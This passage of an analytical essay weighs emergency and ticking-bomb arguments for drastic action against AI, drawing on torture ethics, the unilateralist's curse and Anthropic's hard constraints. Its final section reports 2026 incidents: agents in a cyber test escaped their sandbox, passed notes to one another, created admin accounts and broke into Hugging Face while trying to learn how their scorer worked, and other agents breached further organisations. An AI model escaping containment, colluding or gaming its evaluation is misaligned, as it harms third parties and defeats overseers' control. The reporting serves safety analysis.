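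If a reader sees the Californian version as heroic and the Chinese version as an act of war, the facts in the scenario can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both. There may be a good reason for it, such as the Californians testing their system more carefully. But other people could check that claim against evidence, and the scenario gives them no chance to do so. Or the reader may simply trust the Californians to use absolute power well. The argument is then about who should rule, and it needs much more support than the scenario's deadline provides.

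People who want to stop AI by agreement do better under this test. The treaty Yudkowsky wants makes no exceptions for governments or armies, so an American who supports it has to accept that other countries could shut down an illegal site in Nevada. Some supporters would accept this, but others are probably picturing a strike on North Korea. A treaty that could never be enforced against its strongest members would fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors also apply their argument to both sides, since they describe deterrence as mutual and expect China to resist an American project. A reader who is alarmed that Chinese hackers might quietly corrupt an American training run should be just as alarmed that American hackers might do the same to a Chinese one.

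The race argument can still be made when the actors are exchanged, but that undermines it, because every company and country can use it and each is the "worse actor" in somebody else's version. The history of the leading companies fits this pattern. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that, if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and they helped found OpenAI that year. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's stated reason for its position is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Musk started xAI in 2023, also promising a safer approach. The founders may all have been sincere, and some may have been right, but each time they added another competitor.

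It still matters who the actors are. The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did were surely right about which government was worse, but they overestimated how close Germany was. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that the German project was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because his reason for being there was gone. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Having the better cause did not make the physicists better at estimating the danger, or at stopping when the estimate changed.

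### One mistaken optimist is enough

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that a group can reliably do harm even if everyone in it is well-meaning and sensible. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help people prepare defences or build a weapon. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

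A harmful act does not require bad motives. When several people can each take an action alone, each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person determines the outcome. When the action is in fact harmful, that person is also the most mistaken.

Say that ten actors could each carry out a harmful act, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that at least one of them does it is

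$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If ten actors decide independently and each is 95% reliable, the harmful act happens about four times out of ten. With twenty actors the figure is 64%. To reduce the risk for ten actors to 5%, each would need an error rate of about half a percent.

If all ten rely on the same report, the chance falls towards 5%. AI companies share a lot of evidence, but each tests its own systems privately and has its own reasons to trust them.

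If several groups get AGI within about two years, as Yudkowsky expects, the first to attempt a pivotal act will tend to be the one with the most confidence in its system. Some groups will be confident because they tested better, and others because they missed a fault. An outsider who knows only that a group was willing to go first can't tell which reason applies, and the group may not be able to either.

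Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The actors can share their evidence and talk. If they can't talk, each can draw conclusions from the others' restraint. For example, if nine similar people with similar evidence could have acted and didn't, a tenth who is about to act alone should treat their restraint as evidence that he has made a mistake. The actors can also agree to follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with it.

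Requiring agreement can prevent most wrongful acts and still rarely block a justified one. Suppose that three of the ten actors must approve before anyone acts. With the same 5% error rate, the chance of a wrongful act drops from 40% to about 1%. If the emergency is real and each actor has only a 60% chance of recognizing it, at least three will recognize it about 99% of the time. Real actors are less independent than this, so the gain would be smaller, and an interrogator with an hour left may not have time to collect three approvals.

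### Why a good reason is suspicious

The curse arises from random error, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that people who break moral rules for a good cause also err systematically in their own favor, because humans evolved to profit from power. In his example, a young revolutionary sincerely believes that the old chief is corrupt and that he himself would rule for everyone's benefit. After he wins, he finds reasons to rule much as the old chief did. He doesn't have to lie, because his ancestors did better when they believed what they told others. So a person's sense that seizing power would be best for the tribe is weak evidence that it would be.

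Yudkowsky advises keeping the rule against seizing power even when breaking it seems to be for the good of the tribe. He considers a philosopher's example in which murdering one innocent person will certainly save five. He replies that he runs on "corrupted hardware" and so "can't occupy the epistemic state you want me to imagine." This goes further than Luban's complaint about uncertain facts, because an official could check every fact about the bomb and still be unable to check his own reasons for wanting to act.

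The evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test. The advice does not depend on it much, because history has many examples of rulers who took emergency powers for the public good and kept them.

The 2008 essay is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later view that whoever first has AGI must carry out a pivotal act. A founder who concludes that his company, and no other, must take control of the world's computing power for everyone's sake closely resembles the young revolutionary. Yudkowsky could answer that stopping people from building a deadly machine isn't the same as ruling them, and that the alternative is extinction. The young revolutionary would have said something similar about the old chief. Yudkowsky's public proposal for a treaty fits the essay much better, since it doesn't ask anyone to trust the good intentions of a single group.

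### The attack of April 2026

At about 3:40 in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters.

Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, hit the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document calling for the killing of AI executives, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). He is charged federally with attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison,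 and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins added state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

He has pleaded not guilty and the law presumes him innocent. As of July, no court had ruled on the allegations. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, but that the defence was not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

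PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026): "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for." It said the man was not one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which drew a warning from the moderators, but had taken no other part in its work. PauseAI also argued that people with real fears about AI need peaceful ways to act on them, because otherwise some will act alone and without support. The group has an interest in making this argument, but it is probably right.

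We can learn little from the case about arguments for drastic action against AI, and if the defence is right, it may be mainly about a mental illness. Its relevance to the ticking-bomb story is limited to the question of who might act on the argument. A philosopher can stipulate that only a calm and well-informed official will ever do so, but somebody who makes the same argument in public can't choose the audience, and anyone in it may be ill, isolated or certain of something false.

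### When the one who decides is an AI

People also bring emergency arguments to AI systems. Suppose an AI agent has access to a company's network, and a user tells the agent that a rival's system is escaping and that only a destructive cyberattack in the next ten minutes can stop it. The user may be telling the truth, or may be a criminal, a prankster or an employee testing the agent. The agent usually can't find out which.

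Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has rules that cover such cases. Most of the document asks the model to use judgment, but it also sets a few "hard constraints" that the model must never cross, whatever the context or instructions. Among other things, these forbid helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, attacking critical infrastructure, and helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society. Claude should stay firm against seemingly compelling arguments for crossing these limits, including arguments it came up with itself. It may grant that an argument is interesting and plausible, and still decline.

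The hard constraints limit what Claude does and don't give it goals to pursue. Claude must never help build a biological weapon, but the constitution doesn't require it to prevent biological weapons by any means available. This blocks the ticking-bomb argument at the step where the listener concludes that he may do something terrible to prevent something worse. Refusing also never breaks a hard constraint, so nobody can force Claude to break one constraint to keep another. Under the constitution, Claude should respect a constraint now even if it predicts that doing so will lead someone to retrain it to violate one later.

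Anthropic's reasons resemble Luban's objections. The model often can't verify what people tell it, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

The unilateralist's curse is worse for an AI than for ten companies. If a model held ten million conversations a day and wrongly concluded in one in a million of them that an emergency justified crossing a limit, it would make that mistake about ten times a day. Asking a second copy would help less than asking a second person, because the copy would probably fall for the same argument.

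Interrogators already work under clear and absolute rules. Luban thinks that only such rules keep ordinary, lawful interrogation from turning into abuse, because the work consists of dominating another person's mind. He cites an American interrogator whose instructors warned so often about the military prison at Leavenworth that by the end of the course he could hear its name in his head. When soldiers heard mixed messages about whether the Geneva Conventions applied in Afghanistan, the rule against abuse stopped protecting anyone.

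In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with no inbuilt tendency to be corrupted by power might rightly do what a human should refuse to do. Anthropic holds its models to a stricter standard, at least for now, because nobody can yet look inside an AI and confirm that its values and reasoning are sound. Even if an AI were free of the human weakness for power, it would need some way to show this to people who can't take its word for it.

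A model may not have learned to follow the rules published in its constitution. Anthropic also decides what the limits are and can change them. But at least one rule applies even to requests from Anthropic, since the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help the company seize power illegitimately.

### What self-distrust costs

A rule that no argument can override will still apply when an argument against it is correct. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude may face situations where a constraint feels wrong or even is wrong, and that a model that never goes rogue won't do so even when going rogue would be good. Anthropic says it accepts this because it can't yet distinguish models that go rogue for good reasons from those that do so for bad ones.

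When human beings distrust their own judgment, the results can be terrible. On 16 March 1968 an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw American soldiers killing unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of people they were about to reach, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He then had the villagers flown out. A pilot who had reasoned that young men in wartime should distrust their own urge to defy the army would have flown on.

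Self-distrust can also be selective. Researchers at an AI company who believe that their work is dangerous may tell themselves that they could be mistaken, that wiser people have thought about it, and that speaking up would be arrogant. Believing this also helps them keep their salaries and friendships. If people should suspect arguments for taking power because they stand to benefit, they should suspect arguments for staying silent for the same reason. Yudkowsky's advice does not excuse the researchers' silence, because it concerns breaking moral rules for a good end, and resigning, testifying or refusing an order seldom breaks a moral rule.

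Bostrom and his co-authors also describe the reverse problem, in which an act needs everyone's consent and one mistaken pessimist can stop it. If a good treaty needs the agreement of ten governments, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. In a real emergency, letting any one government veto a shutdown would be as dangerous as letting any one government order one.

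Thompson had to rely very little on his own judgment. He could see the bodies, and he did not have to estimate whether the soldiers would kill or predict a chain of effects over several years. Most people would want any pilot of any army to do the same, so his decision passes the test that the Californian company fails. He threatened force only to protect the people in front of him, and once they were safe he flew back and reported what he had seen to his superiors.

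## When is a simplified hypothetical a fair tool?

Thompson could see what was happening, but people who argue about torture or AI usually have to imagine events that nobody has seen. If the objections to the ticking-bomb story applied to every imaginary case, they would rule out much ordinary moral thinking.

People use the story for three purposes:

- They test whether a moral principle has exceptions. If someone claims that torture is wrong in every possible case, one possible case in which it is right refutes the claim, whether or not the case will ever happen.
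- They design a policy. A law covers every case that officials will bring under it, so its designers need to know how common the genuine cases are and how often officials will mistake other cases for them.
- They justify a particular act, today. The person who acts needs to know whether the conditions in the story hold in the situation he faces.

Shue's two rules concern policies and institutions, and Luban's eight conditions are things an interrogator would have to know before acting. Someone could accept both criticisms and still think torture would be right if all eight conditions held.

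### Testing a principle

McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, defends this use of imaginary cases because they can leave out distracting details. Suppose we want to know whether a person's intentions affect whether an act is permissible. We can imagine two people who make the same movements with the same results, except that one intends the harm and the other only foresees it. No two historical events would match so closely. If people from many cultures judge the two imagined acts differently, that is some evidence that intention matters.

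McMahan was partly answering Albie Sachs, a South African tortured by the apartheid government's security forces. Sachs told a conference that it would be "horrific" to discuss torture through invented situations, and described what had happened to him. McMahan finds the account moving, but he thinks this is because an admirable man suffered under an unjust regime, and that it would be just as moving in a novel. He asks us to replace Sachs with one of the regime's jailers, who was beaten and kept awake until he revealed where to find the keys to the cells in which his colleagues were torturing prisoners. McMahan reacts very differently to the jailer. A true story can therefore distort our view of a principle as easily as an invented one.

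The ticking-bomb story also involved more uncertainty at first. In Michael Walzer's 1973 version, a political leader authorizes the torture of a rebel who "knows or probably knows" where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. As far as McMahan knows, nobody objected to the example at the time. Later writers made the bomb nuclear and removed the uncertainty, which McMahan thinks made the story less realistic but more useful for examining the principle.

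His own example against an absolute prohibition is further from reality. In it, an agent of a brutal regime is on an island a hundred yards offshore, torturing a member of the resistance with a device that causes crippling pain at a distance but no injury. The victim's friends reach the shore, but they need an hour to get a boat. They have rifles and a device of their own, so they can do nothing, shoot the agent, or disable him with pain until they reach the island. Most people think they may shoot him if nothing else will stop him. But an hour of agony harms him less than death, and people who defend others should use the least harmful means that will work. So they should torture him rather than shoot him or leave their friend to suffer.

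An absolutist could reply that disabling a man with pain isn't torture. McMahan answers that the agent and the rescuers both deliberately inflict crippling pain as a means to an end. The agent wants to make his victim do something, and the rescuers want to stop the agent from doing something. That difference seems too small to support an absolute ban on one and not the other.

The absolutist could retreat to a narrower ban on torture for information. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, discusses David Sussman's view that such torture is especially wrong because it turns the victim's will against himself and makes him an accomplice in his own violation. McMahan agrees that using people is generally worse than just stopping them, but he doubts that this protects the bomber, who could end the torture by doing what he ought to do anyway. Someone who finds Sussman more persuasive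 will reject the ticking-bomb argument even if they accept all its stipulated facts. The simplified scenario then helps to show that their disagreement with McMahan is entirely moral.

McMahan also thinks that most people on both sides draw the wrong lesson from the ticking-bomb story. Suppose the captive has ordered his men to torture one innocent person, and that making him reveal where they are would require worse torture than they will inflict. McMahan thinks torturing him could still be permissible. If he is right, torturing the bomber is permissible mainly because he is liable, not because so many lives are at stake.

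This matters for AI because most of the people whom a drastic act would harm are less responsible for the threat than the bomber is. McMahan describes a mixed case in which averting a disaster requires inflicting 100 units of suffering on a man who is only slightly responsible for it. His responsibility makes him liable to 80 units, and only the size of the disaster could justify the other 20. An engineer at a rival AI company who sincerely believes that her system is safe may be liable to much less than that, and a patient whose hospital keeps its records on the same servers isn't liable to anything. So the AI argument has to rest mostly on the size of the catastrophe, which makes it more vulnerable than the torture argument to doubts about whether the catastrophe is coming.

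### A defence based on rights

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff argues in his 2013 book *On the Ethics of Torture* that self-defence can justify torture. In his view, people may defend themselves and others against wrongful attack, with deadly force if necessary. A kidnapper who has hidden a child is still attacking her for as long as he refuses to say where she is. Most torture is less bad for the victim than death, so if the police may kill an attacker to save a child, they may torture one when nothing else will work. Gregory Fried, who opposes torture, sets out this argument fairly in his review of the book.

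Steinhoff doesn't think a low chance of success matters, since a woman who has only a sharp pencil to fight off a rapist still has the right to use it. This case is a poor model for action against AI, though, because the woman risks mainly her own safety, while a failed attack on an AI project could make a catastrophe more likely for everyone.

His real examples are German kidnappings. In the Mook case of 1988, the police beat a kidnapper until he told them where he had put a child in a wooden box, and they saved the child. In the Daschner case, the police threatened a kidnapper with torture and he told them where the boy was, but he had already killed him. The Mook case is much better evidence for defenders of torture than the cases of Murad, Hamoodi or Abu Zubaydah, because the police had the right man and he talked in time. Gregory Fried concedes that it could justify torture, so nobody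 should say that the ticking-bomb story's conditions can never hold.

### Facing the hardest version

In his 2009 post *The Least Convenient Possible World*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends changing a hypothetical so that practical objections no longer apply. His example is a doctor who could kill one healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten patients. If someone objects that the patients' bodies would reject the organs, Alexander asks what they would say if every organ matched. The objection may be medically correct, but it lets the person avoid saying whether the killing would be wrong.

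Someone who opposes torture only because it doesn't work should therefore ask what they would think if it did. Similarly, someone who opposes pivotal acts because the group's AI might be unsafe should imagine that the group knows its AI is safe and that every rival's AI will kill everyone. Many opponents would probably then accept the act and learn that they disagree with Yudkowsky mostly about facts. Others would still object that no private group may take control of the world's computers. They should say so openly, since better evidence about safety wouldn't satisfy them.

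The advice applies to supporters too. For someone who favours an airstrike on a data centre, the least convenient world is one in which the intelligence looks just as alarming but the building contains nothing dangerous.

Alexander's technique doesn't require anyone to act as if the imagined world were real. An earlier version of LessWrong's wiki entry on it says that if that world is nearly impossible, you should accept the argument and dispute whether it applies to reality. Critics of the ticking bomb can therefore accept McMahan's principle without accepting Dershowitz's proposal for torture warrants.

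Other writers have tried to say which imaginary cases are worth discussing. Shue once suggested that "artificial cases make bad ethics", a line that O'Rourke, Chaudhri and Nyland use as their motto in *Torture, Slippery Slopes, Intellectual Apologists, and Ticking Bombs*. The political theorist Mathias Thaler rejects that kind of wholesale scepticism in *Unhinged Frames* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2018). He counts a hypothetical as relevant if it is possible "for us, here and now", however far-fetched, and as irrelevant if we can barely conceive of it. Gregory Fried similarly separates plausible cases, which have happened or could feasibly happen, from merely conceivable ones, which he calls "hypertheticals".

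These tests work well on hypotheticals about torture. The case of a buried child passes them easily, while the case of a nuclear bomb whose hiding place an interrogator can extract within the hour does much worse. The tests are harder to apply to new technology. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new type, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Nobody could have built such a bomb then, but Roosevelt was right to think about it. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would say it deserves the same attention, and people who don't would call it barely conceivable, so the tests can't settle their disagreement. They can still sort the scenarios by their details. A government could discover an unmonitored data centre next year, whereas nobody knows how to build nanomachines that melt every GPU on Earth and do nothing else.

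### From one case to a policy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who, like McMahan, think that torture is sometimes permissible but should never be legal. Steinhoff takes a middle position. He would let a torturer plead necessity under existing law, but he opposes warrants and any other standing arrangement.

People who agree about the ticking-bomb case can still differ about policy, because an argument for a policy needs another premise. The step from "torture is permissible in this case" to "the state should allow it in such cases" assumes that officials can recognize such cases often enough, and will abuse the permission rarely enough, for the policy to do more good than harm. The story can't support this premise, because the narrator tells the listener what kind of case it is.

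Suppose that over some years the police hold 1,000 suspects, one of whom knows where a bomb is. The interrogators have a 90% chance of recognizing him, and they wrongly conclude that 2% of the others know too. If they torture everyone they identify, they will torture about 20 people who know nothing about a bomb, and probably the one who does. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the interrogators. Someone might still accept the policy to save a city, but they could no longer defend it by pointing to the captive's guilt, since most of the people tortured would know nothing.

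McMahan gives several reasons to expect a worse result than this. Officials who consider torture judge their own case. People with unjust aims usually believe their aims are just, and those whose aims really are just will be tempted to "concoct a moral justification" where none exists. States also shield their own torturers. In the interview *Can Torture Ever Be Moral?*, republished by Transcend, he says he worries very much that philosophers' concessions will provide an excuse. Shue has described two American agents who had tortured people and thanked him for his 1978 article, which is only one anecdote but shows what readers can do with a narrow exception.

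Judges may not be much of a safeguard. O'Rourke and her co-authors, drawing on Gross, point to the secret American court that has approved surveillance for intelligence purposes since 1978. In 2002 it approved all 1,228 applications it received. Government lawyers may have weeded out the bad applications beforehand, so the judges weren't necessarily careless. But outsiders can't tell from a 100% approval rate whether the judges are checking anything.

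Some exceptions, such as the law's permission to kill in self-defence, do satisfy the premise. Some people abuse that permission, but few people want to abolish it. Attacks are fairly common, the victim can usually see the attacker coming, and a court can examine the body, the weapon and the witnesses afterwards. A policy of drastic action against AI would have none of these advantages. People outside the company concerned might be unable to see the danger, and if the action succeeded, nobody could observe the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

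The premise also depends on how often the exception comes up. Steinhoff thinks genuine cases are so rare that allowing torture in them won't make it routine, and he notes that torture did not become widespread in Germany after 1988. Gregory Fried replies that Germany has not been under military attack. In a war, many captured officers and scientists know something that could save lives, and Steinhoff himself would allow the torture of a "state terrorist" to stop an indiscriminate bombing campaign. The leading AI companies train new models several times a year. An official who thinks any of these models might escape control faces an emergency every few months, and a policy meant for one occasion becomes the normal way of dealing with AI companies.

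### Acting on the story

Someone might instead want to justify only one act. For that purpose, Krauthammer is right that even an entirely hypothetical case "establishes the principle" that torture is sometimes permissible. But the principle applies only when certain conditions hold, and the interrogator still has to find out whether they do.

A simplified story can help a soldier or police officer work out what to check. McMahan thinks that refusing to discuss such cases is irresponsible, since soldiers and police officers may one day face what looks like a compelling reason to torture, and will need criteria for telling real cases from false ones. He also argues that uncertainty alone can't rule out torture. A police officer who shoots a gunman can't be certain that the man is dangerous or that shooting him is necessary, but we don't conclude that all defensive force is wrong. The risk of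 error is usually much greater with torture, but McMahan sees that as a difference of degree.

Some errors also wrong the victim more than others. McMahan compares two mistaken interrogations. In one, police who know that an attack is coming torture a man who turns out to have nothing to do with terrorism. In the other, they torture a man whom several people filmed throwing a grenade into a school bus, but who turns out to know of no further attack. Torturing either man is pointless, but torturing the first is much worse, because the second man's own crimes made the police's suspicion reasonable. By the same reasoning, a government that signed a treaty and then turned inspectors away from a data centre would have less reason to complain about a mistaken strike than a government that nobody had asked to accept inspections. This is another reason to have inspections in place before anyone needs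 to act.

Gregory Fried worries that extraordinary cases get people used to treating the exception as the standard, because he thinks they acquire judgment by practising on cases they might really meet. He wants a "threshold absolutism" in which torture is always wrong and an official who commits it in an extreme case may at most ask for a pardon afterwards. McMahan would reply that people find the ticking bomb convincing whatever philosophers tell them, so an opponent who denies the obvious will only seem naive. Both may be right, but about different audiences, since an army cadet needs habits that hold up under pressure and a legislator needs to understand why a sound argument about one man doesn't support a bill.

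According to Allhoff's post for the Uehiro Centre, defenders can make the story relevant by finding real circumstances in which its stipulations hold, as in the Mook case, or by using their judgment about the simplified case as a guide to messier ones. The second approach requires more care, because each time a certainty is removed, we have to ask again whether the judgment still holds. Moving from a bomber who certainly knows to a suspect who might know something about an attack next year changes the question several times.

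### Disasters that leave no record

Nobody can learn from past human extinctions as they can from past cases of torture, so people who want to prevent extinction have to imagine it. Shue's rule against basing institutions on imaginary cases is too strict here, because it would forbid preparing for anything that hasn't happened yet. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether the impact would change its orbit, and it did.

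Astronomers can count asteroids and study old craters, but researchers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. This doesn't justify a lower standard of evidence, since the same excuse could be used to defend any prediction of doom. People who expect AI to cause extinction can still say what warning signs they expect, such as systems that deceive their testers or evade smaller restrictions, and others can look for them.

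A writer who has to use a hypothetical can still leave the uncertainty in, as Walzer did with his rebel who only "probably" knows. An AI scenario written this way might have two intelligence agencies that disagree about what a data centre is for, a company that denies everything, and a leader who has three days to decide. It would prepare an official much better than the story of the captive in Paris, though it would be worse for testing a principle.

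A belief isn't false just because it could be used to justify violence, though critics sometimes treat the belief in AI extinction as discredited for that reason. If astronomers announced that a comet was about to hit the Earth, some people might riot, but the comet's path would be the same. Likewise, the belief that AI is harmless could encourage companies to be reckless, but that doesn't show that it is false. The belief in extinction also doesn't lead to violence by itself, since Yudkowsky holds it and rejects violence. The possible consequences of a belief are a good reason to state it carefully, with its uncertainties, and to demand strong evidence before anyone takes drastic action based on it.

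Critics of torture have more historical evidence for their case than critics of drastic action against AI do. O'Rourke and her co-authors cite the Gestapo's torture of the French resistance and France's torture of Algerians, both of which produced little reliable information. They also cite Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who under torture described links between al-Qaeda and Iraq that didn't exist. In Algeria and Vietnam, brutality drove civilians to support the other side. But nobody has carried out a pivotal act or enforced a treaty on AI by airstrike, so predictions like Critch's have to be based on how organizations generally behave.

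Much of the evidence about torture concerns how pain affects prisoners' answers and how inflicting it affects the torturers. A team that disables servers from a distance might avoid both problems, so the evidence about secret programmes is more relevant to AI. American ethics investigations of MKULTRA, the CIA's research into mind control, found experiments on people that were excessive, criminal and irrelevant to the programme's purpose. A hidden sabotage unit could go wrong in the same way without physically hurting anyone.

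The lack of a record doesn't help those who favour drastic action, because they have no evidence that it would work or that the people in charge would stop in time. A government can get some evidence at much lower risk by starting with measures it can undo, such as suspending a training run, and recording how often the alarm was false.

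## What have real AI emergencies looked like?

In 2026, several companies discovered that AI agents, models that work through a task on a computer without a person approving each step, had broken into other people's computers. Investigators published enough detail to compare these events with the emergency scenarios, though nobody has yet had to decide whether to destroy an AI project to save the world.

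The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. The attackers were OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards so that the test would measure their full abilities. The test environment should have kept them off the internet.

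### The break-in at Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a task it couldn't complete without internet access, and it tried to break into one of the few tools it could reach. Other agents soon began leaving one another notes on an internal server. By 26 May some had got onto the internet. Around that time a team at OpenAI saw one agent using the notes and others online without permission.

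On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents sent the server so much traffic that it failed. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders of incident response still didn't realise how much the agents were working together, although another team at the company had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

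The next day agents were passing notes again and were back on the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion, though not who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Its staff had closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. They didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

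When the staff gave records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the work with a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems, but they still did not connect this to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his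 favourite detail because it is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely that day, cut its research agents' network access, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It told the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model responsible and of models derived from it. A month later it was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

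OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it lay outside their task. One agent stayed out because it judged the scheme malicious. The experimental model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved and the only one of the two that OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

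The explanation of the attack changed too. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke in to get the answers to their test. METR later concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check for cheating and disqualify them.

### Medicare, Anthropic and WorkOS

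The other cases are shorter, partly because the companies have said less about them.

In June an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files, though investigators found no patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard in September. By then the intrusion was over, though the government could still repair its website and check what the agent had read.

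Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests misconfigured through human error, the earliest of which dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted its external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta made a similar admission about its own models that summer. Axios notes that both companies came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the attack prompted them to go back and look.

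No AI company was responsible for an autumn breach at WorkOS, which makes infrastructure for software developers. On 25 October an intruder gained access to an internal sales tool, and five days later copied customer records in bulk. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and closed it to the public. It announced the breach on 2 November without knowing who was behind it. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that by 6 November a security researcher had come forward and explained that an AI agent had left the environment in which the researcher was testing it. WorkOS could easily close the tool and reopen it later, but it couldn't be sure of getting back every copy of the records.

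The security company Manifold has counted 59 public incidents, between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has a reason to make the field look careless, but its figures fit the cases above. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions another case, in which an agent altered a third party's database. A company with backups can reverse such a change if somebody notices it.

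### The clean scenario and the record

The people who responded in 2026 seldom knew, in time to act, any of the things that Luban's list requires.

The police in Levin's scenario have two hours' warning of the bomb in Manhattan, but nobody had warning of this attack. Hugging Face did best, catching the agents about two days after they entered its production systems, while they were still inside. WorkOS took five days. At OpenAI, a team noticed the message board around 26 May, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, about 55 days later.

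Faster attacks might not leave anyone time to decide either. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, said on CNN that a swarm of agents had stolen one company's data and encrypted all its files in 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems started to fail. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his account. If he is right, the theft and encryption were finished before any official could have approved a drastic act to prevent them.

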